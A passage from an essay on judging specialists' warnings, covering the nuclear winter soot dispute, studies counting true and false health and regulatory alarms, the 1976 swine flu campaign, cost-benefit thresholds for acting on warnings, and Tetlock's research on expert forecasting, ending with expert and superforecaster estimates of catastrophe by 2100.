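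Only about 2.5% of the Australian smoke was soot. That is 25,000 tonnes, or one two-hundredth of the amount in Robock's smaller war, so the fires confirmed the mechanism on a very small scale. Several nuclear war simulations assume the smoke is pure soot, which heats up more and therefore climbs higher and lasts longer. Smoke from burning buildings is probably in between, since soot makes up about a fifth of it in the measurements the committee cites.

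The Australian smoke also did harm that the war models had not included. It destroyed 3–5% of the ozone over the southern mid-latitudes, apparently because chlorine reacted on the smoke particles much as it does on polar clouds. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) describes newer modelling which suggests that a small war in the tropics could damage ozone as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented that result in Vienna in May 2026.

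The closest precedent is the bombing of 69 Japanese cities in 1945, most of them with ordinary incendiaries. Robock and Brian Zambri estimated in 2018 that the smoke should have cooled the world by 0.1 to 0.2°C. Temperature records are consistent with that, but they are too poor to distinguish such a small change from natural variation.

### How much soot would burning cities send up?

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, examined the same war of 100 small bombs. They simulated the fire and the air around it, using fuel figures from an American suburb, and deliberately overestimated the soot by assuming that all the carbon that burned turned into it. This produced up to 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but no more than about 0.24 million tonnes rose above 12 kilometres. They found no cooling distinguishable from ordinary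 variation.

The two groups largely agree about the later steps. When Reisner's team put 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the stratosphere of their climate model, the simulated world cooled by as much as 2°C, more than Robock had found. The groups disagree almost entirely about whether the fires would lift that much soot.

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that a suburb has far too little fuel to represent the centre of an Indian or Pakistani city, so the simulated fires never grew into a firestorm. Reisner's team then simulated a case with about 726 kilograms of fuel per square metre. This produced a firestorm, but little soot rose high because the fire ran short of oxygen and burned only about a tenth of the fuel. Critics answered that the simulation ended too soon for the rest to burn.

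The soot estimate depends on how much fuel burns. For 100 bombs to produce 5 million tonnes of soot, each must produce 50,000 tonnes. Robock's group assumed that each bomb burns 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. If each kilogram of fuel gives 20 grams of soot, as Toon assumed in a later study, about 190 kilograms of fuel must burn on each square metre, roughly ten times the average for American cities.

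Toon's group reached such amounts by assuming 11 tonnes of fuel per resident and bombs aimed at the most crowded districts. That fuel figure is plausible for some city centres, but fuel per person varies widely. The National Academies committee cites a study of Washington, D.C., in which it ranged from about 3 to 38 tonnes, depending on land use.

The 20-gram figure is also about 2.6 times what researchers have measured from burning buildings. With the measured value, the same fires would produce 1.9 million tonnes of soot and cause a peak cooling of about half a degree. But those measurements come mostly from small experimental fires. Burning oil gives off far more soot, 39 to 53 grams per kilogram in the Deepwater Horizon spill. Cities contain a lot of plastic and fuel, so the true value could be higher or lower than Toon's.

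Not every bomb starts a firestorm. The one dropped on Nagasaki burned about a quarter of the area that burned at Hiroshima, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn.

How high soot rises matters more than how much is released. The world's wildfires release roughly 2 to 4 million tonnes of soot every year, nearly as much as Robock's smaller war, but they don't cause a global chill because most of the soot stays low and rain removes it. In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that weak fires with plumes of 2 to 4 kilometres had a negligible effect on climate. More intense fires cooled the planet noticeably, but the soot stayed up for only two to three years in their model. Other simulations show that water vapour condensing in a plume releases heat that can lift the plume several kilometres higher, so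 the effect would also depend on the weather that day.

I find a cooling somewhere between these groups' answers more likely than either extreme, but nobody has the measurements to show it.

### What the official panels have found

The National Academies committee published its review in June 2025. It ran no models of its own, and Ross (2025) notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the committee mostly avoided ranking one group's studies above another's. It accepted that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world substantially. It was most uncertain about the fires and their smoke, and about how societies would respond.

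The committee did criticise some common assumptions. Many earlier studies were based on far more warheads than now exist, and some were based on countries firing their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. The committee also thought it unlikely that every explosion would start a mass fire. It proposed that future studies use four standard cases, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and that several teams run them through different models and compare the results.

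Little of this has happened. In a lecture at Stanford in October, summarised in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Toon complained that no federal agency had set up a research programme. Some of the missing evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. Satellites can now map the size and type of buildings, which would improve the fuel estimates, and researchers could burn full-sized buildings and measure the smoke.

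The United Nations is carrying out its first study of the subject since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to create a 21-member scientific panel, which has seven working groups. The panel held a public consultation in New York in April 2026 and met in Geneva in September. Its work was still under way according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published in November by Pugwash, a scientists' disarmament organisation. The panel has announced no findings. Its report is due in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the official page of the UN disarmament office (UNODA).

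### Did politics shape the science?

Critics had grounds for suspicion in 1983. Sagan described the results in the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade* almost two months before *Science* published them, and he used them in *Foreign Affairs* to argue for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, called him a "propagandizer". Sergei Tretyakov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, later claimed that the KGB had promoted the idea to stop the United States from placing new missiles in Europe.

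Soviet officials had reason to welcome the theory, but that doesn't show that they originated it. Crutzen and Birks had written their article for a Swedish journal, and Western scientists could check the calculations. Sagan's group had also shown its work to a large meeting of scientists in the spring of 1983, before Sagan publicised it. The stronger complaint is that he presented results from a very simple model with too much confidence. Even Teller, as Ross points out, did not deny that the climate might cool, but argued that nobody could know whether it would.

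Ross makes the same charge against the weapons laboratories. Universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while the laboratories have mostly found mild ones or stressed the uncertainty. The laboratories benefit from spending on nuclear weapons, and a country has less use for a large arsenal if attacking with it would freeze its own territory.

However, affiliation is an imperfect guide to what researchers find. Thompson and Schneider, who did most to shrink the original estimate, worked at a civilian centre. Wagman's team at Livermore found that intense fires could cool the planet. Reisner's assumption about soot made his predicted outcome worse. Robock campaigns openly for disarmament, yet his climate model and the one at Los Alamos produce similar results for the same amount of soot. Motives may well explain why each group chose its fuel loads, but measuring the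 fuel would settle which loads are realistic without anyone having to judge motives.

The UN panel includes people from both camps. Manvendra Dubey works at Los Alamos, and the deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* quotes Tomonaga's hope of showing that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". He reached that conclusion before the study, and it goes beyond even Xia's worst case, in which more than a billion people survive.

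### Did the warning influence leaders?

President Reagan mentioned the idea of nuclear winter in a newspaper interview in February 1985, when he recalled that volcanoes had once brought snow in July and asked what a nuclear exchange might do. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that models of nuclear winter by Russian and American scientists had been "a great stimulus" to him to act. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to around 12,000.

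Gorbachev's remark is the best evidence of influence, but he made it long afterwards, and it flattered both him and the scientists. He had other strong reasons to cut weapons, including their cost and the Chernobyl accident. The American record is evidence against influence. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress that nuclear winter was possible but argued that it supported existing policy, including Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The warning probably added to existing pressure for disarmament. Governments without nuclear weapons cited the climate danger as one reason for the treaty banning them, which they adopted in 2017, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

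### A verdict with parts left open

The mechanism behind nuclear winter is real, as far as anyone has been able to test it. Soot absorbs sunlight, the heated smoke can rise into the stratosphere, and particles there cool the ground. Nobody has shown that burning modern cities would send up enough soot to cool the climate significantly, and we can't judge that part of the warning until researchers measure the fuel and the smoke.

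The 1983 forecast overestimated the sudden cooling from the war it described, which better models put at 10 to 20°C instead of about 35°C. For today's smaller arsenals, the possible effects range from a change too small to detect to a famine that kills billions. The famine estimates depend on the disputed soot figures and on guesses about trade and rationing.

The warning gave no date, so timing can only mean how quickly the cold would come and how long it would last. The early studies described weeks or months of darkness. If large amounts of soot reached the stratosphere, the cold would probably last for years, which would be worse for food supplies than scientists supposed in 1983.

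It is also partly unclear whether the response was worth its cost, because nobody can separate the warning's effect on arms control from the effects of everything else that drove it. The case for the cuts did not depend on the warning being right, since a large nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people even if the climate did not change. The research has cost very little compared with the weapons. Burning buildings and measuring their smoke would narrow the range of estimates most, but nobody has done these experiments in the more than forty years since the first paper.

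## Counting true and false warnings across many cases

Counting how many of five famous warnings proved true doesn't help much in judging the next warning, because the sample is small and not random. Even if someone drew five warnings at random and three proved true, the rate for all such warnings could still be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. People remember these five because they were spectacularly right, were embarrassingly wrong or are still in dispute, but a base rate also has to include the dull warnings that everyone has forgotten.

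### Warned or not, dangerous or not

Weather forecasters score their warnings in a two-by-two table. For slower dangers, the columns should show whether the danger was real rather than whether harm occurred, because action may have prevented it.

| | Danger was real | Danger was absent or tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists warned | True warning (asbestos) | False alarm (swine flu in 1976) |
| Specialists did not warn | Surprise (DES, a hormone given to pregnant women that harmed their daughters) | Nothing to report (most new products) |

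Lists of unfounded panics, like the one in the CSIS commentary, include only cases from the top right cell, and books about ignored warnings that came true draw on the top left. Few people list the cases in the bottom row, and without them nobody can tell how good the specialists were at spotting danger.

Specialists' warnings can be informative even when most of them are false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and that specialists warn about 15 of those 20 and 30 of the 980 safe ones. Two-thirds of their warnings are false alarms, but they catch three-quarters of the dangers. They are also about 25 times as likely to warn about a dangerous technology as about a safe one, a figure called the likelihood ratio of a warning. A warning therefore raises the chance that a technology is dangerous from 2% to 33%.

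Nobody seems to have taken all the steps needed to build a fair sample of warnings. Researchers would first define which warnings count, for example every warning of serious harm in a refereed journal between 1950 and 2000. They would then search the journals of the time, as Peterson and colleagues did for global cooling, and record the details of each warning before looking up what happened. The people scoring the outcomes would not know who gave each warning, and they would need categories for "averted" and "not yet known". Researchers would also start from known harms and search backwards for warnings, to find harms that nobody had warned about.

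### Mazur's 31 health warnings

The nearest attempt at such a count is *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), by the engineer and sociologist Allan Mazur. He took his cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, whose team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public. The team chose 45 for close study, aiming for a representative sample but using no fixed criteria. They left out most workplace dangers, transport accidents and industrial fires. Mazur used 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971. They included warnings about asbestos, thalidomide, DDT, birth control pills and the flavouring MSG, according to *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*, a seminar notice from Mazur's publisher, the think tank Resources for the Future.

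Mazur started from someone else's list, which left him less room to pick cases that suited a conclusion. He scored each warning using about thirty years of later research and judged 18 of the 31 valid, or 58%. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 75%.

He also looked for features that a reader could have noticed at the time. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in the think tank's magazine *Resources*, reports that warnings were true more than twice as often when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution as when it came from a government official or a citizens' group. The officials and citizens' groups must therefore have been right less than half the time. Warnings were also more likely to be true when they appeared alone than when they appeared amid news of other health threats. Neither the amount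 of publicity nor hype from journalists or campaigners made a difference to whether a warning was true.

Rachel Carson's attack on DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962) is an exception to this pattern. She had some scientific training, but she wrote as a journalist and a citizen. Her readers had also just lived through a false alarm over weedkiller on cranberries and a true one over thalidomide.

Mazur's clues are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. He found them in the same 31 cases he used to demonstrate them, and with so few cases some features will separate true warnings from false ones by luck. A proper test would apply the clues to warnings given after 1971. There is also some circularity, because scientific institutions later decided which dangers were real, and they may have favored warnings from their own members. Lawless's list also includes only warnings that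 reached the news. A reviewer for the library journal *Choice*, quoted on the publisher's page for Mazur, pointed out that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that attracted little attention and later proved true.

Researchers also disagree about which warnings were false. Hansen and Tickner re-examined a set of alleged false alarms, including seven attributed to Mazur's book. They accepted none of the seven as false alarms and classed two, mercury in fish and MSG, as real risks. If Mazur counted both as false, reclassifying them as valid would raise his share of valid warnings from 58% to 65%.

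### Eighty-eight accusations of needless regulation

Hansen and Tickner's count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The team searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed academics, industry experts and campaigners, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. Most came from four works, including Mazur's book.

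To accept a case as a "regulatory false positive", the team required two things. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence must show with at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on international scientific panels where these existed, then on national bodies, and on journal articles only when there was nothing else. The list in Hansen and Tickner divides as follows:

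| Category | What it means | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There is a hazard, and people or nature are exposed to it | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | The hazard or the exposure is uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Unregulated alarm | Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The critic overlooked another harm | 7 |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Removing the risk creates a different one | 6 |
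| False positive | Regulators acted, and the risk was not there | 4 |

Only two of the four false positives, saccharin and food irradiation, involve a technology. The United States required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that later turned out not to apply to people. American regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, although studies repeatedly found the food safe to eat. The other two false positives concerned natural diseases. One was the 1976 swine flu programme. The other was southern corn leaf blight, which the US Department of Agriculture expected to ruin the harvest again in 1971, so it had farmers plant extra maize. The blight did return, but it did far less damage, probably because of the weather.

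Four of the 88 cases, or 4.5%, were false positives, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between". But the team reached no verdict on many of the 88. If only the 28 real risks and the four false positives count, the false share is 12.5%. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false would raise it to 35%, which is too high because those 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. If every unsettled case also proved false, the share would be 63%.

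A study of warnings should include alarms that never led to regulation, even though a study of regulators can reasonably leave them out. In 1998 a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link. Many British parents stopped vaccinating their children, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case is not a regulatory false positive. The case also counts against Mazur's best clue, since the alarm came from hospital researchers writing in a leading journal.

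The rules of evidence were uneven too. The team counted a case as false only if scientists were confident that there was no harm, but could count it as real on much less evidence. According to Cox, the team treated a company's contamination of its own product as a sign of a real risk, regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as measured values, and unclear statistical links as proven causes. Under such criteria, the team could class a nonexistent danger as real.

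How the team collected the cases matters more than how it sorted them. All 88 were warnings that a critic had already attacked, so the count measures how often such critics are right, not how often warnings in general are false. It leaves out undisputed dangers, which would lower the share of false warnings, and forgotten false alarms, which would raise it.

The study does show that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. The lists included real hazards such as damage to the ozone layer, lung cancer from second-hand smoke, and PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals. Such a list is not good evidence that specialists tend to raise false alarms unless each entry has been checked.

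Hansen and Tickner also argue that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution, but that doesn't follow from the low count of false positives. They suggest that regulators have concentrated on avoiding false positives, and that courts and slow procedures hold back hasty rules. If so, the count is low because regulators demanded strong evidence. Regulators who acted on weaker evidence would miss fewer real dangers but would also act on more imaginary ones, and we can't tell how many more from a record built up under strict standards.

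### Missed warnings and ignored prophets

By contrast, nearly all of the 14 case histories in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume describe sound early warnings that people ignored until the harm had occurred. For example, a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but the European Union's ban on asbestos did not take full effect until 2005. The volume's closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, points out that nobody monitored the workers' health systematically, although people called for studies of their death rates between 1898 and the 1920s and the methods already existed.

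Officials repeatedly treated a lack of research as a sign of safety. British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. The government's early position depended on cows not passing the disease to their calves, but research on this did not begin until 1989, and it eventually showed that cows could pass it on. Throughout those years, ministers cited the absence of evidence of harm when nobody was looking for any. A British committee warned in the 1960s that giving antibiotics to farm animals could breed resistant bacteria, but researchers did not follow this up until the 1990s.

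A few of the agency's cases belong in the bottom row of the table. Nobody foresaw how DES would harm the next generation, and before 1974 nobody had suggested that CFCs might damage the ozone layer. A fair assessment of specialists' performance should count these surprises as failures to warn.

The volume can't supply a base rate, because its editors were looking for harm. They asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but Hansen and Tickner report that no suitable ones emerged. For the second volume, the European Environment Agency chose topics with advice from its own scientific committee and from the Collegium Ramazzini, a society for occupational and environmental health. These advisers knew a great deal about missed warnings and had little reason to look for false alarms. The two volumes show that missed warnings are common enough to fill many chapters and can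 lead to many deaths, but not that they outnumber false alarms.

*Warnings* (2017), by the former White House officials Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, has the same problem to a greater degree, because Clarke and Eddy picked the experts in the cases below for having been right. Clarke explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that the book began with the question of why disaster investigators so often find an expert who saw the disaster coming and was ignored. The cases include a hurricane researcher who had said that New Orleans's levees were too weak, a seismologist who warned about the Fukushima nuclear plant, and an accountant who saw through Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

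Clarke and Eddy used the cases to derive a "Cassandra coefficient", named after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Its 24 factors cover the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. According to *Warnings*, Garber's (2017) review for a US military journal, they include whether the event has happened before, whether responsibility is spread among many officials, and whether the person giving the warning has an off-putting personality. Clarke and Eddy offer the coefficient as a guide to judgement, not a formula.

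A trait shared by everyone who gave a true warning doesn't help identify true warnings if everyone who gave a false one shares it too. Suppose 1,000 skilled and stubborn analysts each warn that a different company will collapse, and ten are right. Every chapter of a book about those ten would describe someone skilled and stubborn, but a reader who trusted analysts with those traits would be wrong 99 times in 100. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who picks shares for a living, makes this complaint about the chapter on Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. He writes that thousands of equally competent people warn about companies, and that he ignores most of them because their good and bad warnings look too similar. When he applied the book's coefficient to the Madoff case, the accountant scored high but the warning itself and the critics scored low, so the method would have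 led him to give fairly low priority to one of the book's success stories.

The second half of the book is better evidence, although it attracts less attention. Clarke and Eddy used it to list seven dangers that had not yet happened, including a pandemic, an asteroid impact, nuclear winter and harm from artificial intelligence. Because they made the list in advance, later readers can check it against what happened. A pandemic arrived within three years, which counts as a success, but it was an easy prediction, since new pandemics have come every few decades and virologists had been predicting another for years.

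### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

The specialists who recommended vaccinating every American against swine flu in 1976 gave a false alarm, and some people died because of it. Blood tests suggested about 200 young men caught the virus in the small outbreak at Fort Dix, nearly all of them mildly, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the man who then directed the federal institute for infectious diseases. The 1918 strain that the virus resembled had killed about 546,000 Americans, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*.

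Two theories about timing added to the fear of swine flu in 1976. Major epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so some scientists thought they recurred every eleven years and another was nearly due. Others thought dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years. Both theories rested on only a few dates. When Sencer and Millar, two of the officials who had run the vaccination campaign, looked back on it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), more than 37 years had passed since the 1968 pandemic and the next one had still not come.

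David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. After its advisers met in March, he wrote a memorandum that set out four options, from leaving everything to drug companies to a fully federal campaign. He recommended that the federal government buy 200 million doses and let the states give the injections. Some accounts say that during a break in the meeting, he and a few advisers discussed stockpiling the vaccine but rejected the idea because people might die while the doses were on their way. They had some reason to worry, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the big outbreaks began.

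President Ford's budget office asked how likely an epidemic was, how bad it would be, and whether scientists agreed. Nobody gave a number for how likely it was. Sencer was proud of refusing to, and many doctors of his generation thought it unprofessional to state a probability that no experiment could support. On 24 March Ford met a group of leading experts, who voted unanimously for the campaign. Several later said he seemed to have already decided. Because nobody had stated a probability, an expert who thought the chance was 2% and another who thought it was 40% could both have voted yes without knowing they disagreed.

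Contrary evidence soon followed. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A monkey study also suggested that the disease was mild. Six volunteers are a small sample, but their experience matched that of the recruits. No outbreak followed anywhere else that summer, even in the southern hemisphere, where it was influenza season. Sencer said that officials reconsidered the programme three times, but they suspended it only on the third, in December.

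Insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, so in August Congress made the government liable for injuries. Vaccinations began in October. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal, of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. The disorder affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The CDC suspended the campaign. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 among the 40 million who received the vaccine.

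The federal government had spent more than $100 million on the campaign, and the states about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Hansen and Tickner estimate that settlements and legal costs added about $100 million. The episode also had some lasting benefits, including a national system for tracking disease and a much better understanding of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

The evidence available in March was a fair reason to make the vaccine, but a weaker one for vaccinating tens of millions of healthy people in October, after six months without the virus reappearing.

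### How many false alarms are acceptable

Some false alarms are the price of catching real dangers, and simple arithmetic shows how many are worth accepting. Let *p* be the chance that the harm will come if nobody acts, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the share of that loss the remedy would prevent, and *C* the cost of the remedy. Acting pays on average when

*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

If there is a 10% chance of losing $100 billion and a remedy is 80% effective, the remedy prevents an average loss of $8 billion (0.1 × $100 billion × 0.8), so it is worth buying at any price up to that amount. In nine out of ten such cases, the loss will not occur even without the remedy. A government that faced ten such warnings and paid $8 billion each time would spend $80 billion, and would save $80 billion the one time the danger was real. At any lower price it would save money overall, even though its critics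 could point to nine false alarms.

Dividing the cost by *L* × *e* gives the lowest chance of harm at which the remedy is worth buying. For the same loss and the same effectiveness:

| Cost of the remedy | Lowest chance of harm that justifies it | False alarms for each true warning |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.25% | 79 |
| $4 billion | 5% | 19 |
| $8 billion | 10% | 9 |
| $40 billion | 50% | 1 |

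The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how much the remedy costs. Seventy-nine false alarms in eighty warnings is tolerable if the remedy is cheap, but one in two may be too many if it is very expensive.

The cost of acting on a warning includes any harm the remedy does. With the lawsuits, the swine flu campaign cost about $224 million, compared with the $135 million Ford had requested. If a pandemic did as much economic damage as the one in 1968 and the vaccine prevented all of it, the higher figure raises the chance of a pandemic needed to justify the campaign from about one in thirty to about one in seventeen. If the vaccine prevented only half the damage, the chance would have to be above one in nine. Counting the lives at stake would lower these thresholds a great deal. A false alarm may also make people slower to respond to the next warning, though studies of tornado warnings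 differ on how much.

A remedy can pass this test and still be the wrong choice if there is a cheaper one. Suppose that in the $100 billion example a stockpile costs $1 billion and would prevent 60% of the loss. The $8 billion remedy costs $7 billion more and prevents only another 20%, which is worth $2 billion on average. The officials of 1976 needed to compare vaccinating at once with stockpiling in this way, but they could not do so without a probability.

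The rule is also easy to abuse. Someone who can assume any size of loss can justify almost any spending, however small the chance. An assessor should therefore ask for as much evidence about the size of the loss as about its probability. People may also weigh false alarms and missed dangers differently. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov et al. (2026) note that designers deciding how readily a system should warn have had no guidance beyond assuming that users weigh the costs of these two errors equally. They ran a laboratory experiment to measure what people would choose.

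A rough base rate is enough for some of these decisions. If Mazur's sample were representative, 39% to 75% of similar warnings would be true, and a $1 billion remedy for a $100 billion danger would be worth buying anywhere in that range. A $40 billion remedy would be worth buying only if the chance were above 50%. Because that threshold falls inside the range, the decision would depend on the evidence for the particular warning.

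## How much weight agreement among specialists deserves

A rough base rate is enough only for easy decisions. Harder ones require evidence about the particular danger, and often the first evidence an observer has is that specialists are worried. To infer from this that the danger is real, she has to assume that specialists know more than other people, form their views independently, and would be less worried if there were no danger.

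### Do they know more?

Specialists know more facts than outsiders, but those may not be the facts that determine whether a warning is right. The biologists at Asilomar understood gene splicing far better than they understood epidemics. Nuclear winter involves fires, smoke, climate and crops, and an authority on one of these may know little more than a layman about the others.

Specialist knowledge counts most in identifying how a technology could cause harm. It took chemists, for example, to work out that a harmless gas from spray cans would destroy ozone. Specialist knowledge counts for less in predicting the size of the harm, which also depends on how governments, companies and farmers respond.

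### Do they judge independently?

Suppose each specialist is twice as likely to worry about a real danger as about an unreal one, and an observer starts out 10% sure that this danger is real. If ten specialists study the question separately and all end up worried, the observer's odds double ten times, and her belief rises to about 99%. If all ten trusted the same report instead, their views count as only one opinion, and her belief rises to about 18%.

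Specialists share teachers, data and computer models, and they review one another's papers. The National Academy's four reports on ozone relied on much the same chemistry, and all four panels missed the reactions on polar clouds. A young researcher who doubts her field's main fear may also find it harder to get hired.

Specialists who read the same good evidence should agree, so agreement alone is no reason for suspicion. Agreement is the strongest evidence when it comes from people with different methods or opposed interests. Robock's group and the Los Alamos team disagree about the fires, so their agreement on how soot cools the climate is stronger evidence for the cooling than many more papers from either group would be.

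### Would they worry anyway?

People who choose to study a danger often thought it was serious before they began. Hardly anyone would spend a career on asteroid impacts if they thought the impacts didn't matter. Grants and public attention also go to problems that sound grave, and some specialists sell the remedy, as consultants did with the Year 2000 computer bug.

How much weight specialists' shared worry deserves depends on how often they would worry about a danger that wasn't real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, so an observer initially gives each a 10% chance of being real. If specialists worry about 95% of the real dangers and 60% of the unreal ones, they will worry about 95 real dangers and 540 unreal ones, and their worry raises her estimate only to about 15%. If they still worry about 95% of the real dangers but only 10% of the unreal ones, there are 90 false worries,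 and her estimate rises to about 51%.

Other pressures keep specialists quiet. Those who work for the industry can lose their jobs for speaking up, and many scientists dislike sounding alarmist. Banks feared a run on deposits if they admitted to Y2K faults. Suppose these pressures lead a field to warn of only half of the real dangers and 2% of the ones that aren't real.

| Kind of field | Worried if danger is real | Worried if it is absent | Belief after worry | Belief after no worry |
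|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to worry | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Discriminating | 95% | 10% | 51% | 0.6% |
| Under pressure to keep quiet | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5.4% |

A warning is strong evidence when the people giving it stand to lose by it. Paul Berg postponed his own experiment, and several of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had been trying to build them. A lack of warnings is only mildly reassuring when specialists are under pressure not to speak, but very reassuring when they are usually quick to worry.

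The complaint about self-selection has good answers. Some people enter a field because they have seen evidence of the danger, so their choice of career reflects the evidence as well as their temperament. Many others enter for different reasons. Rowland and Molina, for example, set out to learn where a gas went, not to find a threat. An observer can also ask people in a neighbouring field who have the knowledge but no stake in the answer.

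Nobody has measured these percentages for any field, so she has to estimate them, ideally from what the field said about earlier suspected dangers that turned out not to exist. Even a 15% chance may justify acting if the remedy is cheap.

### Tetlock's experts

Starting in the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on politics and economics to estimate the probability of future events. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people, according to a summary of his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007). Optimists did no better or worse than pessimists. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he calls overconfidence his main finding. When experts were 90% sure something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

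In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, experts struggled to beat both specialists from other fields and a simple rule that projected past frequencies forward. The book has a reputation for showing that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) deny this in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, draws the fairer conclusion that experts are bad at forecasting but better than other people.

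Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them, whom he called foxes, forecast better than those who explained everything by one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs. Hedgehogs sometimes foresaw events that almost nobody else expected, such as the civil war in Yugoslavia, but they also predicted a global depression and much else that never happened. Broadcasters prefer hedgehogs because they sound sure and tell a good story. The specialists the public hears from are therefore worse forecasters, on average, than their colleagues, which is another reason to look at a whole field rather than its most famous member.

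Most of those forecasts covered five years or less. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked small groups for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, the last of which could not be scored until 2022. The forecasters estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and, in 1997, also how likely various borders were to change. Tetlock and colleagues scored each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a perfect score is 0 and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

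Specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons, averaging 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better), but about the same on borders, at 0.097 against 0.092. Perhaps expertise helped only with nuclear weapons because a country that wants a bomb needs reactors or centrifuges and years of work, while a secession can depend on a single political crisis.

The nuclear result is also relevant to self-selection. The researchers had predicted that specialists would exaggerate the spread of nuclear weapons, because doing so would make their own work look important. Everyone overestimated the spread, but specialists overestimated it less. The evidence is thin, since only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as specialists, and most forecasters spent about an hour on the questions. The specialists' lead would also have disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out before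 2022.

### A tournament on the end of the world

In 2022 Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and their colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists' forecasts of the gravest dangers with those of good general forecasters. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general, and the other 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead.

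Participants first answered alone. They then joined an online team made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, moved to a team that mixed the two, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the danger from engineered diseases, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive arguments and for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 or 2030. If humanity were extinct by 2100, no one could pay or collect a prize for having forecast it, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

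The overall medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the AI figures come from its later post on AI. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
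| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

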